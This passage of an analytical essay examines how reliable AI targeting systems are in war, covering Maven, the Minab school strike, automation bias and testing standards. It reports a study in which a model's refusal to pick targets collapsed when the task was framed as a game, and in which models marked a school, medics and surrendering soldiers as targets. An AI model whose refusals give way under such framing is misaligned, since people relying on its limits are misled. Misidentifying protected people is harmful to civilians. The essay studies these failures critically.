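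Overall accuracy is a misleading measure when few of the people in an area are fighters. In a district where 100 fighters make up 1 per cent of the population, a system with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent is 95 per cent accurate, but a program that never reported anyone would be 99 per cent accurate while missing every fighter.

For nine in ten reports to be correct in that district, the system could wrongly report only 10 of the 9,900 civilians, a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent. With 10 fighters in the district, it could wrongly report only about one civilian in 10,000. The detectors discussed so far have no published false-positive rate for civilians, so their distance from either figure is unknown.

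Bo points out that states do not agree on how much error is tolerable, and asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate. Any answer has to specify what the error rate is a percentage of. In the second row of the table, 85 per cent of the reports are wrong, which exceeds both limits, but the system misclassifies only 5 per cent of civilians, which is far below them. People under attack have more reason to care about the number of wrong reports, 495, which cannot be calculated from either percentage without the size of the population.

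Armies can raise the base rate by choosing where to look. If shots have just come from a building with 40 people inside, and 20 of them are fighters, a system with the same error rates would correctly report 18 fighters and wrongly report one civilian as a fighter. This is a good reason to combine cameras with other sources. The combination works only if the other source is right about the building and the civilians inside are no harder to tell from fighters than civilians elsewhere. They may well be harder to tell apart, because they are sheltering from the same battle in the same poor light.

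### Repeated looks

The calculation assumes that the system classifies each person once. A drone over a city may capture the same person many times, and each classification is another chance of error. If the false-positive rate is 0.5 per cent per classification and errors are independent, a civilian classified 20 times has a 9.5 per cent chance of being wrongly reported at least once. If all 9,900 civilians were classified 20 times, about 940 would be wrongly reported, rather than 50.

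Real errors are rarely independent. Some come from noise or an odd angle and disappear a moment later, as with Maven's flickering boxes. Others have a lasting cause, such as a crutch that resembles a rifle, and recur whenever the system sees that person. A common remedy is to report someone only after several detections in a row. This removes many of the brief errors but does little to prevent the lasting ones. It can also make the lasting errors more dangerous, because an operator may mistake 20 matching detections for 20 independent pieces of evidence.

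Civilian weapon detectors, which scan security camera footage for guns, face the same difficulty. A camera that records ten frames a second for ten hours produces 360,000 frames. If the software wrongly reports a gun in only one frame in 100,000, each camera produces three or four false alarms a day, and a school with 50 cameras would get 180. The supplier could still truthfully advertise 99.999 per cent accuracy on frames without guns. The number of false alarms per day and how the police respond to them matter more to the people in the building.

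### A low error rate can include every toy gun

These weapon detectors would be the closest civilian test of the toy-gun problem, since schools contain both children and objects that resemble weapons. But a general false-alarm rate would not show how often the detectors mistake toy guns for real ones, even if an independent laboratory measured it on real footage.

A low false-positive rate, like good calibration, can hide a complete failure on one kind of case. Suppose 20 of the 9,900 civilians in the district are children with toy guns, and a system classes all of them as armed fighters, along with 30 other civilians. Its false-positive rate would be about 0.5 per cent, the better of the two rates in the table. Yet it would misclassify every child with a toy gun, compared with about 0.3 per cent of other civilians.

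Conversely, a detector trained on many examples of toys might recognise all 20 children correctly but make 50 errors about people with brooms and crutches. Its overall rate would be the same. Telling the two systems apart requires counting errors separately for children with toys, people on crutches and every other group that the system could easily mistake for fighters.

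## Do people do better, and do they catch the machine's mistakes?

People also mistake harmless objects for weapons, so a detector's errors about toys and crutches should be compared with people's errors. In the US military's comparison, human analysts identified 84 per cent of objects correctly and Maven about 60 per cent, but the comparison didn't measure how often either mistook a civilian for a fighter.

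Military records are a poor source for such a figure, because an army can count people it kills by mistake as fighters. The Intercept (2019) criticised the US military for describing people killed in Somalia as associated with the armed group al-Shabaab without explaining what that meant. The military classed one of the dead as a terrorist although that person apparently lacked even this link. An army cannot so easily count dead allies as enemies. A US strike in Somalia in September 2016 killed up to 22 friendly troops, according to Shabibi, about half a year before the Pentagon launched Maven.

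### A second to decide

*The Police Officer's Dilemma*, a 2002 paper by Joshua Correll and colleagues, studied this error with a simple video game. Pictures of men appeared against ordinary backgrounds, each man holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, a wallet or a drinks can. Players pressed one button to shoot and another to hold fire. They made few mistakes when they had 850 milliseconds to respond. With 630 milliseconds they made more, and they shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men.

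Human mistakes therefore also follow patterns. The study can't show how often drone crews make mistakes, because crews usually have more time than the players did but see far fewer pixels.

Whether people identify a threat correctly depends on the information they receive as well as on their eyesight. In November 2014, a police officer in Cleveland, Ohio, shot dead Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old who had been playing with a replica pistol. The officer fired within about two seconds of arriving. The man who called the police had told the dispatcher that the gun was probably fake, but the dispatcher didn't pass this on to the officer.

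Cases like this show that people make the error, but not how often. Working out the rate would also require counting the toy guns that officers recognised as toys, and those encounters leave hardly any records.

### Eight hours of video in Kabul

Drone crews often have more than two seconds, but more time doesn't always help. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, US drones followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. When men loaded containers of water into the car, the people watching took them for explosives. The US then struck the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

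Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the US Air Force, blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. His public findings did not blame an algorithm, though some later summaries do. The crews had been warned of another attack and thought they had found the attacker's car, so each stop and each container seemed to confirm it. A longer video can help observers tell children at play from fighters, but in this case eight hours of video gave them more to misread.

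Image recognition could not have determined what was in the containers, because a container of water looks the same as one full of explosives. But it might have helped people notice a child. Said found that the video showed one near the target about two minutes before the strike, although this was easy to miss in real time. A detector with a class for children, if it worked at that size and angle, could have drawn a box around the child, which could have led someone to stop the strike.

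### Barisha and the cost of finding more

At Barisha in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a commander ordered the attack that killed two men. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) gives a reason they missed it. Most of the American cameras and sensors were pointed at the compound that special forces were raiding, 300 metres away. Software isn't distracted by a raid, which is a real advantage for a force worried about enemy reinforcements.

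If the survivor's account is true and the men were farm workers going home, the mistake was judging the vehicle to be a threat. A person made that judgment under pressure, knowing little of the vehicle's history. But the detection still mattered, because without it the commander would not have faced that decision.

Suppose commanders misjudge 5 per cent of the vehicles brought to their attention. If human observers find 100 vehicles, the commanders will misjudge five. If software finds 200, they will misjudge ten, even though every detection is correct. To keep the number of mistakes at five, they would have to halve their error rate to 2.5 per cent.

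### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at 156 or more, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The city's prosecutor had reached the same total in April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reports that the prosecutor's total included 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Bloomberg counted 123 children among the dead.

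The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Walls and separate entrances had since divided the two, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings years before the attack. American records still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express's retelling of Bloomberg's reconstruction.

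The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing the Los Angeles Times, that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its replacement is years late. The images of the site were seven years old. As in Cleveland, somebody had the right information, but it didn't reach the people who fired.

The known cause is stale data. No published account describes a detector that mistook the school for a barracks. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the Americans had also relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The mission considered this reckless rather than merely negligent. President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, which doesn't contradict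 a finding of recklessness.

According to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon investigators named over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause of the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The Pentagon had not released the investigation as of mid-October 2026, so outsiders can't check what the investigators meant by over-reliance.

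According to the New Indian Express, some military staff expected Maven to flag inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that nobody had built, and they could take the lack of a warning as confirmation that the intelligence was sound. Palantir has since developed a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

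The proposed target also went through several reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, who remained highly confident that the site was military. They had to assess more than 1,000 targets within days because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before the attack.

US Central Command's team for identifying risks to civilians had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school. One person working twelve hours a day for three days on nothing but these 1,000 targets would have had about two minutes for each. The original ten would have had more than 20 minutes for each, long enough to compare an old satellite picture with a new one.

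### Would software have noticed the playground?

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel and search far more public information than an analyst can. Reuters had found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who noticed something odd would normally have asked for a computer comparison of the images. However, reviewers who see only the old image cannot notice a change, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

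That is a good reason to run such a comparison automatically on every target, but a weaker reason to ask a general-purpose model what the building is. *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an article in Albanian, describes a test by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of the research institute Vals AI. They gave 14 current models sharper satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed children on the playground, and asked them to identify the military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of ordinary runs.

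The question assumed there were targets, and a real military compound lay next door, which probably pushed models towards marking something. A question a reviewer might ask, such as whether anything at the site suggests civilian use, might have produced a better answer from the same images. Recent pictures were not enough for this model, so replacing the seven-year-old ones would not by itself have guaranteed a correct answer.

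Jaff and Ozerov also showed the models almost 200 camera views from drones over a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine, as well as real drone footage. Some models repeatedly marked ambulances, medics treating the wounded and journalists in press vests. They also failed to recognise that soldiers who had put down their weapons and raised their hands were protected. These models did not reliably recognise the outward signs of surrender, as Wood had argued machines can, although a system built for the purpose might.

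Results differed a lot between manufacturers, but a model could do well for more than one reason. GPT-6 Astra was willing to choose targets in 6 per cent of ordinary runs, but in 92 per cent when told that the exercise was a computer game. The low figure must therefore have come largely from reluctance to take part, and a model that refuses to choose targets spares a school whether or not it recognises the building as one. Jaff and Ozerov stress that they did not measure accuracy in real combat, for which these models are still too slow.

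### Somalia before and after Maven

Single strikes can't show whether software makes targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi looked for a pattern across a campaign in an investigation published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026. According to Manson, Maven arrived at a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had records of alleged American strikes in Somalia from long before then, so Shabibi could compare the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures used to calculate the deaths per ten strikes in the table.

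| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per ten strikes | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 3.9 deaths per ten strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

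The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise may be due to chance. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large roughly a quarter of the time.

The rules also changed, which is a larger problem. In March 2017, Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Before that, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes how the Pentagon lowered the threshold for strikes that year, moved approval out of the White House and let lower-ranking commanders authorise them. Each of these changes could have made strikes more frequent and more dangerous, with or without Maven.

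The timing also suggests that much of the escalation had causes other than Maven. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than three times the previous year's total. That year ended in January 2018, so Maven had been in Somalia for at most seven weeks of it. The "before" period in the table already includes about nine months under the looser rules.

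None of this rules out Maven as a cause. The software was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, so we would expect more strikes if it succeeded. It was also unreliable at first, and Manson's book reports that the first models' accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was at times below 10 per cent. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because Shabibi reports that the models had trained on thousands of hours of footage from there. However, Manson has said that the project began with footage from the Middle East. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

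To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes made without it in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but without those records there is also no proof that it increased harm.

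### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Armies usually answer worries about software errors by pointing to the person who approves each target. This safeguard works only if that person rejects wrong proposals. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy justifies, may lead people to accept a wrong target because the software marked it, or fail to look for something because the software didn't report it. The staff who expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence may have made the second kind of mistake.

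The officer who described accepting Maven's suggestions one after another and the source who spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender may both have shown automation bias. But speed alone doesn't prove bias, since an expert can confirm a clear picture of a tank in a second. To test for bias, researchers would have to show the same pictures to similar people with and without the software's label, including pictures for which the label is wrong. If people shown a wrong label make more mistakes than people shown no label, the difference measures the bias.

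The table shows how much this matters in the earlier example, a district of 10,000 people where a system correctly reported 90 of 100 fighters and wrongly reported 495 civilians. It adds a reviewer in two hypothetical versions. In one, the reviewer judges the picture without seeing the software's label, has the same error rates as the software and makes mistakes independently of it. In the other, the reviewer sees the label first and accepts 80 per cent of the wrong reports and 98 per cent of the correct ones.

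| Review | Wrong reports left | Correct reports left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 90 | 15% |
| Without seeing the label | about 25 | 81 | 76% |
| After seeing the label | 396 | 88 | 18% |

A reviewer who judges without seeing the software's label is no better than the software, but removes 95 per cent of its false reports because the two seldom make the same mistake. This review also results in nine more missed fighters. A reviewer who starts from the label removes only a fifth of the false reports. Hiding the label until the reviewer has made a judgement would be a simple remedy, but it takes time, and armies bought the software to save time.

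The assumption that the reviewer and the detector make independent errors is also the one most likely to fail in a city. If a toy and a rifle both appear as a short dark line, the reviewer has no more information than the detector and may well make the same error. A reviewer helps most with mistakes that people find obvious, such as Maven mistaking a cloud for a school bus.

Adding reviewers doesn't catch errors that leave no trace in the material they review. If one error in ten is of this kind, and each reviewer independently catches 80 per cent of the others, two reviewers would miss about 14 per cent of all errors, and five or even a hundred would miss about 10 per cent. At Minab, the reviewers apparently all worked from the same wrong record, so each new approval added confidence but no information. Checking that record once against an outside source, such as a recent image or a business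 listing, could have helped more than another approval.

Better software can make reviewers worse at catching errors. When one proposal in ten is wrong, reviewers find errors often enough to keep looking, but when only one in 50 is wrong, hours may pass without an error and their attention drifts. Suppose 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors, so that 2 per cent of all proposals are wrong and get through. If better software cuts the error rate to 3 per cent, but the reviewers relax and catch only 30 per cent of the errors, 2.1 per cent get through. These numbers are invented, but they show how an army could buy a much better model and end up with about as many wrong targets as before.

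Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Maven, told Albergotti that people could rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their critical review. He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined so much as a profession over two decades that he could barely find staff for it in 2017. Reviewers can correct software only if they could do the job without it, and an army that relies on the software for years may train fewer people who can.

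### One model in every drone

Maven did worse than human analysts in the US military's own figures, so supporters of this technology are wrong when they say that a machine can never be worse than a human. A more careful claim is that software should replace people wherever it makes fewer mistakes at the same task. Heller's argument leads in that direction, and Albergotti compares the technology to self-driving cars, which still have terrible accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers.

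The car comparison doesn't account for an increase in the number of strikes. A self-driving car mostly makes journeys that a person would otherwise have driven, so fewer accidents per journey means fewer accidents in total. Targeting software also adds targets, as it did at Barisha. When strikes rise from 64 to 153, as they did in Somalia, harm per strike has to fall by 58 per cent to keep total harm the same. Albergotti acknowledges this, warning that automation could make deadly errors at scale.

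Dawes's objection, that every copy of a model makes the same mistake, would hold even if the number of strikes stayed the same. Suppose that during a war, drones observe 1,000 children with a new kind of toy gun. If human crews have a 3 per cent chance of misjudging each child, independently of the others, they will make about 30 mistakes, and almost certainly between 10 and 50. If instead there is a 3 per cent chance that training has taught a model to treat this toy as a rifle, the expected number of mistakes is still 30, but the model will be wrong about either none of the children or all 1,000.

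An army has strong reasons to prefer the crews, even if the model is equally good on average. If the crews make thirty scattered mistakes, the army has time to notice that something is wrong, whereas the model could misidentify hundreds of children in the first days, before anyone has investigated a single case. A general test might not reveal the problem beforehand, because it may not include the new toy.

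Real models are less uniform than this. Light and angle vary, so even a model with a bad rule will sometimes get a toy right. Claude Opus 5.5 did not mark the school at Minab in 31 per cent of ordinary runs. But relying on this variation for protection would be risky. If an army ran that model five times on each image and followed the majority, it would mark the school about 82 per cent of the time, assuming the runs were independent and had the same error rate. A majority vote reduces errors only if the model is right more often than not. Models from different manufacturers would be a better check on one another, if they don't all share the same gap in their training data.

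People's judgements are less independent than those in the 3 per cent example. The players in Correll's game shared a bias, and the people watching the car in Kabul shared a belief about its driver. Soldiers follow the same doctrine, so when commanders decide that men with certain characteristics count as fighters, every drone crew repeats the decision. The wrong entry for Minab was much like a fault in a model, because for years everyone who consulted the database got the same false answer.

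As with a model, one correction would have been enough, because a new database entry would have removed the school from every target list. But somebody first has to find the shared error and get the correction to the system that chooses targets. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab found the error about seven years before the missile struck, but no correction reached that system.

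## What would show that a system is reliable enough to use in a city?

At Minab, the wrong database entry was not corrected until a missile hit the school. Tests can reveal some of a targeting system's errors before anyone is killed. The size of the test needed depends on the error rate that users can accept. In the earlier example of a district with 10,000 people and 100 fighters, nine in ten reports were correct only if the system wrongly reported no more than about one civilian in 1,000 as a fighter. With 10 fighters, the limit was about one in 10,000.

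### Thirty thousand pictures without a mistake

Suppose testers show a system pictures of *n* different civilians, and it classes none of them as a fighter. It may have been lucky. If it is wrong about a share *p* of civilians and the trials are independent, the chance of a faultless result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95 per cent confidence, testers can rule out every error rate for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The limit is:

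$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A system that makes no errors on 300 pictures could still have a true error rate of 1 per cent, which would mean 99 wrongly reported civilians in the district. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pictures without an error.

A good system can also fail a test by bad luck. The table compares three tests that allow different numbers of errors. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass each of them only 5 per cent of the time.

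| Errors allowed | Pictures needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,600 | 46% | 99% |

A system twice as good as required would fail even the largest of these tests more often than it passed.

These tests average over all civilians, so a system could pass and still be wrong about every child with a toy gun. Testers therefore need enough pictures of each group that the system might confuse with fighters. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of 20 groups, the system must classify 3,000 pictures per group, or 60,000 in total, without an error. But a system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 in every group would make six errors on average in 60,000 pictures, and would pass only about once in 400 tests. If testers allow up to three errors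 per group, they need about 7,800 pictures per group, or 156,000 in total, and the same system would pass about 85 per cent of the time.

The trials also have to be independent, so testers can't count each video frame as a separate trial. If 30,000 frames show 300 people, and the system treats each person the same way in every frame, the testers have run only 300 trials. If the system makes no errors, the test then shows an error rate below 1 in 100.

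### Test sets with the same gaps as the training data

Developers usually collect one set of pictures, train the system on most of it and set aside the rest at random for testing. If nobody in the collection uses crutches, nobody in the test does either. The system can pass such a test, however large, and then misidentify the first person on crutches it observes. Similarly, a test on footage held back from Afghanistan might have confirmed the success rate of Maven's models there without showing how far it would fall in the Philippines.

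A better test uses pictures that other people have collected in the city where the system will operate, or one much like it, from the height at which the drone will fly. Testers can also ask volunteers to walk under the drone with crutches, toys and rolled carpets. This produces enough examples of rare cases but makes them more common in the test than in the city, so testers have to calculate an error rate for each case and weight it by how common the case is in the city.

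Volunteers can act out only the situations that somebody has thought of. In the earlier estimate, 80 of every 10,000 people were in situations missing from the training data. A system that was wrong about one in eight of these people would reach the limit of 1 in 1,000 even if it made no other errors. To find such errors, an army could run the system over a city without acting on its reports, and send people to check those reports on the ground. This is practical in a city at peace, but few of the situations that war creates will occur there.

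### Retraining restarts the count

Retraining a model can change answers that its developers didn't mean to change, as it did in two of the detectors tested on military footage. A perfect test result from before retraining is therefore weak evidence that the retrained model is reliable.

Testers can run the old pictures through the new model within hours, but the result counts only if developers have never used those pictures to correct the model or to choose between versions of it. Suppose they make 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test with 30,000 pictures, so if the results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes by luck and the developers field it. To prevent this, testers have to keep their pictures secret and replace them from time to time, which is slow compared with retraining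 a model overnight, as the Americans did in 2022.

A recent US memo shows the pressure to test less often. The defence secretary signed it on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under it, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

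The memo covers only systems for defence against drones. If a similar rule applied to software that recognises people, its effect would depend largely on whether retraining counted as a material change. Retraining with a few hundred extra pictures can change the model's output for any picture, even though the addition looks minor.

### What the American rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. It also requires a legal review when the military buys or modifies such a weapon. The international lawyer Aurel Sari discusses the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That definition doesn't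 cover decision-support software such as the Maven Smart System, because a person approves each target.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive to account for AI's growing abilities. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, lists "assurance" among the four pillars of the new policy, meaning that AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No updated directive appears to have become public by late November 2026, so it is still unclear how anyone would have to demonstrate reliability.

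Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on such uses but doesn't provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

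### Can the software recognise a red cross?

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that American testing has a gap because the Pentagon does not require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, or the red cross, red crescent and red crystal that mark people and objects under special legal protection. According to the article, these emblems are probably missing from the training data or treated as background. Aid organisations also act in ways that resemble an army, such as driving in convoys, using armoured vehicles, storing goods in guarded compounds and talking to armed groups by radio to avoid being shot at.

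The article proposes a pass/fail test in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Before using a system in their region, commanders would also have to confirm that it had been validated for local aid groups and civilian conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could help by setting standards and providing training pictures.

Emblems are a good place to start because their designs are fixed, so testers can photograph or render as many examples as they need. The test must specify the camera and its distance from the emblem. In the earlier example, where each pixel covers 14 cm, a 2-metre red cross on a roof is about 15 pixels across, but a 10 cm cross on a medic's armband is less than one. A system could therefore pass a test on ambulances but be unable to recognise any medic on foot. Many aid groups also use their own logos, which vary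 by country and are harder to list.

Fighters might paint red crosses on their trucks if they learned that the software never proposed vehicles with that marking as targets. Just Security replies that the enemy's crimes do not cancel an attacker's duties, and a person using a decision-support system could still examine a suspicious truck.

The article is less convincing when it suggests that algorithms may have matched water containers to a pattern for car bombs in the 2021 Kabul strike and a later Israeli strike in Lebanon. It concedes that outsiders cannot know how those targets were chosen. Most civilians wear no emblem, so emblem recognition would not have helped either family, and it would not help a child with a toy gun.

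### Testing the operators together with the model

A model that passes all these tests can still contribute to a wrong strike if its users trust it too much or have too little time. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey therefore want armies to evaluate the whole system before using it, including the data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the speed of work. They argue that AI companies mostly test their models in calm, static conditions to compare them with competitors. Safety tests for language models concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave out military decision support.

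Testers could check the whole arrangement by running an exercise at wartime speed, planting wrong proposals among the real ones, and counting how many the reviewers approve. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to catch about 30 planted errors in a row to show that they miss fewer than one in ten. This takes far fewer trials than testing the model, although reviewers may be more alert when they know that an exercise is under way.

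Shoker and Dorsey also want independent auditors, and they want governments to prove before deployment that their systems can work within the law, rather than leaving others to prove harm afterwards. The staff for such work is shrinking; the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians went from about 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says the centre developed a layer of civilian information for the Maven Smart System, and that its tools cut the time for validating such information by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this and that saving time doesn't make the information more accurate.

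### How much doubt is too much?

No treaty sets a maximum error rate. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Sari explains that the duty concerns conduct, not results. Attackers must take the steps that are practically possible in the circumstances, and an honest mistake after careful checks need not break the law. How much doubt should stop an attack is disputed:

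| Who | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| United Kingdom | Only substantial doubt gives a person the benefit |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United States | Honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |

A weapon that attacks only if its confidence score exceeds a fixed threshold, say 0.9, may meet one of these standards in one place and fail it in another. Precision depends on the base rate, so the same score can leave very different amounts of doubt. In the district where only 15 per cent of reports were correct, a report by itself fell short even of Norway's standard.

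Sari considers the search for one fixed threshold misconceived, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what is at stake. A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a fighter, *A* the value of hitting a fighter and *H* the harm of hitting a civilian. The expected gain exceeds the expected harm only if *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which gives:

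$$p > \frac{H}{H+A}$$

*p* must exceed 90 per cent if the harm is nine times the value, and 99 per cent if the harm is 99 times the value. The law doesn't prescribe this formula, and commanders would disagree on the numbers, but it explains why a soldier under fire may act on less certainty than a planner who has a week to decide.

The ICRC goes further, holding that a person's status depends on context and values that no formula can capture. The example of the farmer with his rifle supports this view, since even a score of 0.99 for "armed person" doesn't settle his status. Numbers are still useful for the factual part of the question, because an army can't be tested against a threshold it refuses to state.

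### Who verifies the target?

Sari divides verification into four steps: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. The duty applies to the particular person or object, so an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets still has to check whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a lorry.

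With an autonomous weapon, people and software share these steps. Sari's first example is the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars. Its operators decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets and store the radar signals to look for. The weapon then detects a signal, compares it with the stored ones and attacks. This takes little judgment, because the signal is the feature that makes the object a target.

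Sari's second example is modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided bomb that can recognise targets in camera images. In normal use, an operator assigns each bomb its target. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for several kinds of vehicle and chooses which to attack. This version would rely on learned shapes and textures that only stand in for the legally relevant facts, so the legality of each attack would depend much more on how well recognition worked.

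The ICRC says that before people activate a weapon that finds its own targets, they must complete the legal assessment of every strike it might make across the whole area and period of use. Sari replies that nobody can fully verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. For the same reason, nobody can yet weigh the expected harm to bystanders against the military advantage, as the law also requires. He sees three options. The weapon can send its findings to a person, which slows it down. It can make the assessment itself, which current software can't do well enough. Or it can call off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

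In a city, the third option depends on finding civilians, and many target detectors have no class for them. If a detector has an 80 per cent chance of finding each person in the street, it will miss a lone child one time in five and the attack will go ahead. Testers would have to measure the detector's recall for civilians, and for children in particular, as well as its errors about fighters.

### Is matching a careful soldier enough?

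Hughes, a legal scholar who examined deep learning for target recognition around 2019, concluded that fully autonomous weapons should not use it. He argued that these algorithms cannot understand context and that people can hardly follow how they reach a decision. A network can therefore appear to work while relying on the wrong features, and neither the lawyer who reviews the weapon nor the commander who uses it can tell. He accepted that the algorithms could comply with the law in some very narrow circumstances, and he would lift his objection if developers made them explainable and able to understand context.

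Newer models can describe a scene and give reasons in plain language, but this does not show that they meet both conditions, because the reasons may not match how the model reached its answer. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school at Minab as a target in most runs, although one picture showed children on the playground.

Explanations may not be essential, however. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because large trials have shown their effects. Tests could justify using a detector in the same way if they were large enough and resembled the conditions where it would be used. Hughes's objection is strongest when the tests are too small or too different from those conditions, because users then need to know which features the detector relies on to judge whether it will work in a new place.

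Defenders of autonomous weapons would accept a system that errs no more often than careful people doing the same job. The law partly supports this standard, since it requires feasible precautions rather than perfection. Shoker and Dorsey add that the standard can rise, because an army may have to take further precautions once technology makes them feasible.

Testers can also measure whether the software matches people by giving both the same pictures and the same time. If people are wrong about 1 per cent of civilians and the software about 2 per cent, each must judge roughly 1,800 pictures for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, each must judge about 18,500. The result also depends on which people are tested. A tired operator with 20 seconds per target is easy to beat, but the word "careful" implies a rested team that can ask for another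 camera angle.

### Keeping the system away from civilians

An army that can't prove a low error rate can instead use the system only where there are few or no civilians to misidentify. Most autonomous weapons have so far operated under such limits. Sari's example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980. It fires at missiles and aircraft, which are military by nature, in places where civilians are mostly absent. The same reasoning supports the argument Bateman and Manson discussed, that a crude detector may be good enough in a stretch of sea that merchant ships have left. Manson added that the attackers would then need to be especially careful about their own vessels.

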